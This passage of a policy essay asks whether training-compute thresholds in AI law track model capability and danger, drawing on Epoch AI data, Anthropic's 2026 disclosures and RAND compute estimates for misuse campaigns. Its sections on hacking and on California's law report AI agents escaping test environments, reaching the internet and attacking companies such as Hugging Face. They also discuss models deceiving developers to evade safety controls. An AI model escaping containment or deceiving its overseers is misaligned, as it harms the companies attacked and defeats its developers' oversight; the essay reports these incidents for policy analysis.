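The newest and most capable models are most often missing from these studies. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that accuracy rose with compute on two benchmarks, and that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same amount. Many of the top performers, including o1, were absent because Epoch AI had no compute estimate for them. The gap remains in Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, which puts GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at about 152 but lists no training compute for it. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a member of its staff said that smaller models also get less complete coverage, because Epoch AI tends to test frontier models first.

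These omissions could make compute look either more or less predictive than it is. If the missing models have both very high compute and very high ability, leaving them out narrows the range of the data and understates how much compute explains. If their developers relied more on better methods, the sample lacks cases that compute predicts poorly. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute. Including them hardly changed the shares of variation, but it made progress at the frontier depend less on scale. Their sample ends in March 2025, so it provides little evidence about the period when reasoning training became a large part of total training compute.

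Benchmarks also introduce errors. According to Ho and colleagues, the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on the much easier WinoGrande. Neither test would show the difference in ability within its pair, however much the models differed in compute. The ECI avoids this problem by putting easy and hard tests on one scale, but it doesn't correct for questions that have leaked into training data. A leak raises a model's score with almost no extra compute, so the gain looks like efficiency in a study like that of Mertens and colleagues. Some of the 41-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models may therefore reflect familiarity with the test. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics in particular, where the gap was 186-fold.

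## Whether the leading models are the ones trained with the most compute

Lawmakers want compute thresholds to catch the most capable models, which the statistical studies cover worst. For those models, defenders rely on the historical record. Transformer's claim in 2024 that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute can mean three things:

- The best model at any time came from the largest training run.
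- The developers with the best models have the most compute overall.
- The largest training runs keep growing.

A threshold counted in FLOP per model depends mainly on the claim that the leading models come from the largest training runs. A company could have more chips than any rival and still train its best model with fewer operations than a rival did, if it used its chips mostly for research or for serving customers. The growth of the largest runs affects where a legislature should set a threshold, but it doesn't show which model is best.

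### The biggest runs and the best scores

GPT-4 fits the defenders' account. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than any earlier language model, and it was the most capable model of its time.

The models from the largest later training runs did less well. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 the same month. Outside estimates put both at around 3 × 10^26 FLOP, far below the LifeArchitect.ai figure for GPT-4.5 that Mertens and colleagues used. Grok 4, released in July 2025, also had one of the largest estimated training runs.

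None of the three seems to have set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the scores behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's o1 led in December 2024 with about 142, GPT-5 raised the best score to about 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 154 that November. If o1 was GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, as Epoch AI thinks, a modest amount of extra training on an older model was enough to outscore the models with the largest pre-training runs of the following months.

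This is good evidence against the strict claim that the largest run produces the best model, but weaker evidence against using compute to find a group of leading models. GPT-4.5 had the highest score in Mertens and colleagues' main sample, which left out reasoning models, so a regulator looking for the 10 to 20 most advanced models would have wanted it on the list. The index is also too imprecise to rank models a few points apart with confidence. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

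### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used more training compute than the one before it. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, because reasoning training was adding far more ability per FLOP than further pre-training. OpenAI could therefore get a better model sooner by starting from a smaller base model and concentrating on the later stages of training. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because reasoning training would itself need a lot of compute as developers scaled it up, and OpenAI was acquiring far more chips.

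OpenAI has still not published training totals for any of these models, but it has published a closely related measure, the loss of its models after pre-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports this loss on internal OpenAI code that the company had held back from training. (He uses the term log-perplexity for the loss described earlier.) GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8.

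In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses OpenAI's graph to compare the models in between. By his reading, GPT-5.2's pre-training was hardly better than GPT-4's, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did much better than either, and about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

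These figures support Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 and help explain why the ranking by FLOP went wrong. The extra compute in GPT-4.5 lowered the loss, as the scaling laws predict. OpenAI then got more ability from a base model with a higher loss by training it to reason. Pachocki warns that his measure doesn't capture this, because chain-of-thought reasoning adds a great deal of ability without reducing perplexity.

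OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the graph's comparisons across that change. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since the held-back sample was small.

The forecast for GPT-6 is harder to judge. Mowshowitz describes a "huge leap" in pre-training from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. That makes a larger training run likely, but research also lowers the loss, and OpenAI doesn't separate its effect from that of compute.

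A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In the simplest scaling law, with α at 0.05, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76, the level at which Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, corresponds to an increase in effective compute of

(0.91 / 0.76)^(1 / 0.05) ≈ 37 times.

Better methods might have supplied all of that. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite gains of two- to sixfold a year, which over three years would multiply effective compute by between 8 and 216 without any increase in FLOP. The figure of 37 is a crude estimate, because researchers fitted that α to ordinary text and because the simple formula leaves out the floor below which loss can't fall. Including a floor would raise it, perhaps by a lot. Epoch AI's forecast is therefore plausible, but the published losses can't confirm it.

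### Anthropic's models below 10^26

The most direct evidence about 2026 comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in early December that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. The Chinese newswire Cailian Press (财联社) reported this as a statement by the company in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

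Claude models were among the best available for much of that year. Willison (2026) noted that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 10 November, ranked first at the time on Artificial Analysis, a site that combines benchmark scores into an index. McCandlish didn't name the models he had in mind, so it's unclear whether they include Fable 5.2.

If he is right, the American state laws have a considerable gap. They define a frontier model by FLOP alone, so a model could advance the frontier without being a "frontier model" in any of the three states. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be less affected, because a model trained with less than 10^26 could still exceed it several times over.

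The statement fits what Anthropic had said before. In a March blog post, Willison (2025) reported the company as saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Claude Mythos, introduced in 2026, was probably much bigger. It cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, takes as some evidence that it was about five times as large. He suggests that Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute for that generation, one it couldn't keep repeating.

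Outsiders' guesses about Mythos show how hard it is to place a model on one side of the line from public information. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses from the memory of the chips that Anthropic uses that Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters in total, perhaps 800 billion of them active for each token. Another commenter asks why the active share should be so high, when Kimi K2, an open model from China, activates only about one parameter in thirty. Suppose Anthropic trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with its small Qwen3 models. The two views then give

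6 × (800 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

6 × (333 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

before any reasoning training. One figure is above the state threshold and the other below it, although the commenters agree about the model's total size. Neither would conflict with McCandlish, since "most" allows for exceptions.

He also gave no totals for individual models, so a reader can't tell a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 2 × 10^25. He didn't explain how Anthropic counts compute either. California's law uses the same 10^26 figure, which gives the company a reason to keep careful records, but the law has no express rule for several kinds of compute, including the compute used to train a teacher model. Companies release small models more often than large ones, so it isn't surprising that most fall below 10^26. The important part of his claim is that "some"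 of the models below that figure advanced the frontier.

It also concerns only released models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's finding that the acceleration in Anthropic's progress is much clearer when its unreleased models are included. These internal models are stronger than the public ones. If any of them took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, Anthropic's best model could be above the line while its best released model was below it. Anthropic could also have used an internal model to train a released one, and the released model's compute total would then be low for the reasons given earlier. No public information shows whether either happened.

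Outsiders can't check the claim either. METR had the best chance of doing so. Its staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw internal data, including training compute, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of their report. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

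There are still some reasons to believe him. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz points out that anything it published at that time could expose it to legal claims. That risk may explain why it gave so little detail, but it also gave Anthropic a reason not to publish anything false. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, said that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, more than absolute compute. However, Anthropic had an interest in showing that capable models need less than 10^26 FLOP, since it had proposed a federal threshold of 10^25.

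### Ten times less than the leaders?

A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had given a very different impression. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he objected to that proposal partly on the grounds that leading models used about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. The article gives no source for his figure and doesn't name the models it applies to.

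The two statements are compatible if Sacks was describing other companies' models. That would be the worst case for defenders of thresholds, because Anthropic would have matched or beaten rivals with less than a tenth of their training compute, and even a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have missed some of the models that advanced the frontier. This wouldn't be extraordinary, since by the estimates drawn earlier from Mertens and colleagues' data, a model with ten times the compute of another developer's model scores lower about 18 percent of the time.

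But Sacks's figure may have been too high. Suppose every leading developer trained its best models of 2026 with between 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The state threshold would miss all of them, though a ranking by compute might still put them in roughly the right order. McCandlish gave no figures for rivals, so his disclosure can't distinguish this case from the previous one. If true, it is strong evidence against a fixed line at 10^26 but only suggestive evidence against ranking models by compute.

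The comparison with older models doesn't settle it either. A Claude model released in September 2026 and trained with just under 10^26 FLOP would have used about a third as much compute as Grok 3 or GPT-4.5, which came out 19 months earlier. If training efficiency across the field improved two- to sixfold a year, that would explain a 3- to 17-fold gap over that period, so Anthropic would not need to have been unusually efficient.

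### Where the rest of the compute goes

A company's total compute is many times what it uses to train any one model. Anthropic had to describe its spending when it prepared to sell shares in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works out the division from its prospectus:

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
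|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* gives the same totals. The company doesn't disclose how it divides the $5.93 billion between training and research. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, the money would pay for about 85 such runs in six months. That price was optimistic, and reasoning training may cost more per operation because chips spend much of the time generating text. Even at three times the price, the money would pay for 28 runs. If most Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, their final training runs can have used only a small part of the money.

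Much of the remainder probably went on experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments, since researchers need a lot of compute to test, for instance, whether a new algorithm still works at larger scale. McCandlish, too, says that compute matters enormously for research. A developer with plenty of compute can therefore use it to improve its methods and then train a model with comparatively little.

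In the earlier formula for effective compute, E = A × C, the efficiency A may itself depend on research compute, R. In that case

E = A(R) × C.

A law that counts FLOP per model measures training compute (C) and ignores research compute (R). Suppose, with invented numbers, that efficiency rises with the square root of research compute. One company spends 2 × 10^27 FLOP on research and 8 × 10^25 on training its model. A rival spends 2 × 10^26 on each. The first company's research makes its training √10, or about 3.2, times as efficient as the rival's. Its model therefore has about 1.26 times as much effective compute, despite using only 0.4 times as much training compute. The first company has the better model and used more compute in total, but only the rival's model is above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

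This would reconcile McCandlish's disclosure with the view that compute is decisive. The defenders would then have been right that compute is important, but wrong about which compute a threshold should count. But how quickly efficiency rises with research compute is unknown, and discoveries made at one company spread to others that didn't pay for the experiments. DeepSeek's methods, for example, are well known partly because it published them.

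In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) connect research compute to progress over time. From 2019 to 2025, the length of task that models can complete, on METR's measure, grew at a constant exponential rate, and so did compute. They assume that ability depends on training compute and algorithms, and that investment in compute also improves the algorithms. Growth in task length should then be proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grew half as fast, task length would also grow half as fast.

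The argument shows how compute could drive progress that looks algorithmic, but the historical data can't establish that it does. Any other input that grew steadily over those six years, such as the number of researchers, would fit the data equally well. The model also assumes that software can't improve itself without more hardware. METR's later findings about Anthropic cast some doubt on that assumption. As Mowshowitz summarises them, the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI doing research probably accounted for most of the difference. But the AIs doing this research run on chips, and their work is part of the "internal use" in Anthropic's accounts, so some of the speedup still comes from compute.

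### Whether the best developers have the most compute

The evidence supports the claim about total compute better than the claim about single runs. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five AI developers with the most resources (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence lab) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own about a third, but much of it serves cloud customers and recommender systems. Epoch AI guesses that their AI labs used about half of that share, or 15 percent of the world's total. That leaves at most about a third of the total for the other three developers.

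OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose models took the top places mentioned above, are all among the five, so a large stock of compute looks close to necessary for leading the field. It isn't sufficient, since xAI trained the first model estimated above 10^26 FLOP without taking the ECI record. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains why the estimates are too uncertain to show that the order within the five matches the order of their models. It isn't clear how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's ordinary business, or whether chips that a cloud company uses to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should count as OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI thinks that including the cloud companies' own services could add up to another 5 percent of world compute.

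A developer outside the five can come close to a recent leading base model. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft recently ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's held-back text and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The losses are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. This is only weak evidence against using total compute as a guide, because Microsoft owns a great many chips and OpenAI's newest models have moved well beyond that level.

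Success can also lead to more compute, because successful models bring in money to buy it. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while its compute spending was 3.8 times as high. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had consistently had too little compute to meet customer demand and had to buy capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Some of the compute that leading developers have today is therefore the result of models they trained when they had much less. The direction of causation may not matter to a regulator who only wants to identify the leaders, but it matters more to anyone who expects the biggest spender to stay ahead because of its spending.

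### Whether the largest runs are still growing

The growth in compute used for the largest training runs is well documented up to early 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it grew 4.6-fold a year and projected that this trend could continue until 2030. There is very little evidence for the period after early 2025, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published training compute totals for their leading models.

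If the trend had continued from Grok 3's estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by December 2026. One outside estimate held that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 for a run of nearly that size, 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but that does not mean OpenAI has used them for a single run that large. Sacks's 10^27 is a fifth of the trend figure and would mean that the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 1.9 a year since Grok 3. Sacks's number is too rough to support a growth rate, but together with McCandlish's statement it suggests that the leading companies may not be putting their new chips into single runs as quickly as Epoch AI expected.

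The number of models above 10^26 is weak evidence in the same direction. Epoch AI's central projection was 10 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. For the start of 2027, its conservative scenario, in which AI progress disappoints and investment levels off, gave about 10, and its aggressive scenario gave about 80. The Mondaq summary identified only a handful in July 2026, and McCandlish's statement rules out most of that year's Claude models. The comparison is inexact because Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats all versions of one base model as a single model. A developer could also have passed 10^26 without disclosing it. But the true count may well be nearer 10 than 30, even though investment has kept booming.

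Developers also face a physical limit on how long single runs can grow at the old rate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the stock nearly doubles every year. A run that took 2 percent of the world's capacity would need about 42 percent five years later. Developers could delay this by training for longer, but not for many years. Epoch AI found that two of the three scenarios in its own projections implied unreasonably high total power demand for 2030, so it lowered the investment figures. Its central scenario still has a developer spending $200 billion on one training cluster in 2030.

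## Whether compute predicts risk as well as capability

Governments adopted compute thresholds to prevent harm, so even if compute ranked models perfectly by capability, the thresholds would be of limited use unless the most capable models were also the most dangerous. Even Heim and Koessler think compute predicts harm less well than it predicts capability. The size of that difference depends on the kind of harm.

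### From compute to harm

A regulator who uses training compute to anticipate harm relies on a chain with three links:

training compute → capability → hazardous capability → harm

Hazardous capability is the ability to do a particular dangerous thing, such as break into a computer network. A model trained on specialised data can have it without much general capability, and a very capable model may lack it if the developer left that data out. Whether this capability leads to harm depends on the safeguards around the model, who has access to the model, and how widely people use it.

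When several loose connections follow one another, the connection from end to end is usually looser than any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each stage has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, that the relationships are linear, and that each stage depends only on the one before. The correlation between compute and harm is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Compute would explain 64 percent of the variation in capability but only 26 percent in harm. The real share for harm could be even lower, because the most capable models may also have the best safeguards. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers can monitor users and block dangerous requests. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) expects criminals to turn to small models that they can run themselves, without monitoring and with weaker safeguards.

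For harm that people cause deliberately, a rough formula is

expected harm = N × m × s × u × L

where N is the number of people who can use the model, m the share of them who try to do harm, s the chance that the safeguards fail to stop them, u the amount the model adds to their chance of success, and L the damage if they succeed. More training compute mainly raises u. Suppose a large model on a company's servers adds 10 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, but its safeguards fail only 1 percent of the time. A smaller model with published parameters adds 2 points, and anyone can remove its safeguards. If everything else is equal, the smaller model is twenty times as dangerous.

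The same formula also shows why a threshold might work. If u is zero, the expected harm is zero, however many people have the model. So if no model below the threshold can help with a kind of attack, a regulator only has to test the models above it for that ability. But the threshold will miss much of the danger if small models can already help.

### Biology

One danger the state laws target is expert-level help with a biological weapon. To give an amateur such help, a general model would need broad knowledge and the ability to correct mistakes over a long project, so the leading models would plausibly be the first to provide it. It is less certain that this help would lead to harm. Puri points out that someone with a design for a virus still needs a laboratory to make it, which gives governments a chance to guard the materials. But a single design might be enough for a catastrophe, and making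 and distributing a vaccine may be much harder than releasing the virus.

Specialised biological models can require far less compute because they learn one subject from data about it. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold and a millionth of the American one. That much computation would cost about $70 at the price Heim and Koessler assumed for renting chips. Puri estimates that using AlphaFold to predict the structures of 559 proteins takes between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, at most a hundredth of what training took.

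AlphaFold used a thousandth of the compute needed to reach even the separate threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order. The model that Hooker cites as passing that threshold used only a seventeenth of the compute set by the European threshold. Lowering the general threshold far enough to include AlphaFold would make little sense, since it would also cover Gemma 3 1B, a very small language model that took about 120 times as much compute as AlphaFold.

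AlphaFold shows that a model can be very good at one scientific task with very little compute, but neither biological model is evidence of danger. Whether a low-compute model could be as good at a dangerous task depends partly on whether suitable data exist and who holds them, so controlling access to the data looks more promising than counting operations. An amateur might also need a general model's help to interpret a specialised model's output, and a compute threshold is more likely to cover the general model.

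### Hacking and loss of control

Compute is a more plausible guide to the risk of a long cyberattack, because small gains in reliability at each step greatly improve the chance of completing the whole attack. Models well behind the leading ones might be almost useless for such an attack, even if the leading ones were quite good at it.

The incidents of 2026 fit this account. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes several in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the five developers with the most compute, broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies. But both developers also test their models for hacking and have published some of what went wrong, so the public might hear of such incidents from them first even if smaller developers' models could do the same. And if McCandlish is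 right that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of the models involved may have been below the American threshold.

Loss of control requires a model that can get round its restrictions and tries to. It does not require a malicious user, so N and m drop out of the formula. More training compute probably makes a model better at getting round its restrictions. Whether it tries depends on how the developer trained it and the task the developer set, and how far it gets depends partly on how well the developer isolated it. Two models with the same training compute could differ completely in these respects. The incidents so far can't show how quickly the risk rises with compute, because there are only a few and they all involve leading developers.

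Training compute also doesn't measure how much a developer uses a model internally. A company could run thousands of copies of a model on AI research without adding to that model's training compute. In November 2026 California published a review of its AI safety laws, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which dealt partly with AI systems that help design their successors. CalMatters reports that its proposals would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and would let the government limit the practice. These proposals also treat compute as a sign of risk, but they concern the compute a company uses for research rather than for training one model.

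### Deception on a small budget

The case for a link between compute and harm is weakest for mass deception. Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, estimated how much computation four kinds of campaign would take with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters, using real cases to set the scale:

- **Targeted phishing:** about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees, as in a 2015 fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti over $46 million.
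- **Political bots:** about 65,000 posts in two weeks, the output of 13,000 automated accounts that tweeted about the Brexit referendum.
- **Fake nude images for blackmail:** about 100,000 pictures, based on the spread of an app called DeepNude.
- **Voice fraud:** a live telephone call in a cloned voice, for which the system has to transcribe the victim's words, write a reply and speak it within seconds.

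Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, image and audio, and estimated how much arithmetic and memory traffic each would need, largely from measurements on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Since nobody knows exactly how long the messages would be or which models an attacker would choose, Puri repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Puri then discarded the extremes and widened the remaining range tenfold at each end, to allow for extra computation, such as researching the victims, and for more efficient software.

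A single V100 or the chip in a high-end Apple desktop could meet most of the resulting estimates, and neither is subject to American export controls. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would exceed even the upper estimates for all four campaigns.

The figures for the bots are easy to check. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Puri allows for 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written by a model with 2 to 30 billion parameters. The two ends of the range are therefore

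2 × (2 × 10^9) × (50,000 × 50) = 10^16 FLOP

2 × (30 × 10^9) × (100,000 × 100) = 6 × 10^17 FLOP.

An Nvidia A100 at its peak speed would perform the larger number in about half an hour, though generating text in practice is slower.

Puri then considers whether governments could simply tighten their limits on access to compute, and compares the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI. The table shows Puri's estimates for those uses beside the calculation for the bots.

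| Activity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing eight hours of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a 1,000-person organisation's email for phishing, eight hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| **Writing the posts for the political bots** | **10^16 to 6 × 10^17** |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10^17 to 10^18 |
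| Training a recommendation engine | 10^18 to 10^19 |

These figures do not fit Puri's conclusion that each of the ordinary uses takes more compute than any of the campaigns, because the bots need more than the call centre or the email screening. The email screening estimate also looks too low. Screening 100 emails for each of a thousand employees, at 100 tokens an email, takes 10 million tokens, but Puri's calculation uses 800,000. The larger number would raise the estimate to about 10^16 FLOP, at the bottom of the range for the bots.

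The policy conclusion still holds. A compute limit low enough to stop the bots would also stop people from training recommendation engines, and might stop protein research. This is an argument against restricting who can run models, as export controls on chips partly do. The thresholds in European and US state law instead count training compute, which Puri did not measure for these campaigns.

But training thresholds have a similar problem. A model with 2 billion parameters, trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The American threshold is 200,000 times higher, and training such a model would cost a few hundred dollars at Heim and Koessler's price. If lawmakers lowered the threshold that far, it would cover student projects. Even a model at Puri's limit of 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold. Many such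 models are already public, so new duties on their developers would not stop people from using them.

Puri's estimates show that criminals could afford to run these models, but not that the campaigns would succeed. Puri accepts that researchers have not fully established that models of this size are good enough, but cites some evidence that they are. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote more persuasive political messages than a human control group, and were as persuasive as many larger models. In another, people shown faces from a small image generator identified the fakes only about 60 percent of the time. If a small model is already persuasive enough for a fraud, a larger one adds little to u.

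Success also depends on things other than the model. The Brexit campaign needed 13,000 accounts as well as 65,000 posts, and a social network can close accounts. Puri assumes that a campaign of the same size would have a comparable effect, but counting operations can't establish whether the original changed any votes. Puri does accept that limits on compute would help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of autonomous drones.

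### Other rules for other harms

Discriminatory decisions have even less to do with training compute. Among the critics, *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes a simple program that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. The program considered details such as income and dual nationality, and it systematically discriminated against minorities and low-income families. The agency pursued people for debts they did not owe, some families were separated, and some of those affected killed themselves. The program needed very little computing power, but it did so much damage because the agency relied on it to make decisions about people who had little chance to object.

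This is strong evidence that low-compute systems can do serious harm, but not that a law should drop its compute threshold. A more capable program might have made fewer mistakes, or officials might have trusted it even more. Either way, the remedy would be rules on how an agency may use such a program, including human oversight and a way to appeal. Defenders of the thresholds agree that such harms need other rules. The European AI Act already has separate rules for AI used in decisions about benefits, asylum and jobs, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Van der Geest also recommends sector-specific requirements, and would keep FLOP as one measure among several.

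The remaining disagreement is partly about priorities. Van der Geest thinks compute thresholds direct attention to speculative disasters and away from people AI is already harming. This is a fair criticism of a government that passes only a threshold, but it applies less to one that also has rules on existing harms. California's November review covered only catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters, though its coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors would also make it easier to test models for other harms.

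The defenders claim that new dangers from general models appear first in the most capable ones and reach cheaper models later. Some of Puri's own evidence fits this. Among more than 5,000 open models, the number of parameters needed for an average score of 35 percent on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. A small model can now do what only a much larger one could do before, so governments that examine large models have some idea of what smaller ones will later be able to do. But parameter counts don't measure training compute, and some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. The early warning also helps only if someone acts on it before the ability spreads, and a law that regulates only large models won't stop small ones from catching up.

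### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's law

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to McCandlish, California's review found that relying on the 10^26 threshold had kept such incidents out of the law's scope. If so, the threshold missed the kind of danger its defenders expect it to catch. Press accounts instead attribute the exclusion to the law's very narrow definition of a reportable incident.

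The law has separate tests for capability and risk. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers of models above the compute threshold must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception against its developer to get around safety controls. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage would usually not qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion might have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI, but escaping from a poorly secured test is not necessarily deception.

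An incident has to meet both tests. If the intrusion was not on the list of reportable incidents, the effect of changing the law would depend on how much compute OpenAI had used to train the model:

| Model's training compute | Lower the threshold only | Widen the list only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Below 10^26 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |

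Lowering the threshold would not have been enough in either case. The compute threshold is therefore at most part of the explanation, unless the intrusion already met the definition of an incident.

In September the governor also ordered the review to consider changing the definition to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CalMatters reported at the time that advocates of stricter regulation wanted a lower threshold for reporting that would cover the recent hackings. The November review recommended that developers report more kinds of incident, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

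McCandlish may still have described the review accurately, since it could also have criticised the compute threshold. A press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists baseline standards for "all AI companies" among the recommendations. Taken literally, that would extend some duties to developers below the 10^26 threshold. But the release doesn't list a change to the threshold, and CalMatters describes a proposed requirement to demonstrate emergency shutdowns as applying to developers of large systems, so some test of size may remain.

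McCandlish's point may be more relevant to his own company, Anthropic. Its agents also broke out of tests, and he says most of the Claude models released that year were below the threshold. A wider list of incidents would not make a break-in by one of those models reportable unless California also lowered the threshold or extended the reporting duty to models below it. OpenAI has not published the training compute of its recent models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same is true of the Hugging Face intrusion.

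## How accurate a legal trigger has to be, and what can be paired with it

Any compute threshold will cover some harmless models (false positives) and miss some dangerous ones (false negatives). Whether it is still worth having depends on how serious those mistakes are and whether a second test can easily remove some of them.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 100 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A threshold at 10^26 FLOP flags 20 models for review, including 6 of the dangerous ones. A threshold at 10^25 flags 60, including 9. The lower threshold catches 3 more dangerous models at the price of 37 more reviews of harmless ones. If M is the harm from missing one dangerous model and R the cost of one needless review, the lower threshold is better when

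3 × M > 37 × R, or M > 12.3 × R.

The lower threshold is a weak predictor of danger. Only 15 percent of the models it flags are dangerous, compared with 10 percent of all models. It is still better than the higher threshold if missing a dangerous model is as bad as 13 needless reviews.

If the law covered only models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and came from a large company, it would cover 25 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones.

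| Rule | Flagged | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 20 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 60 | 9 | 1 | 51 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP and a large developer | 25 | 8 | 2 | 17 |
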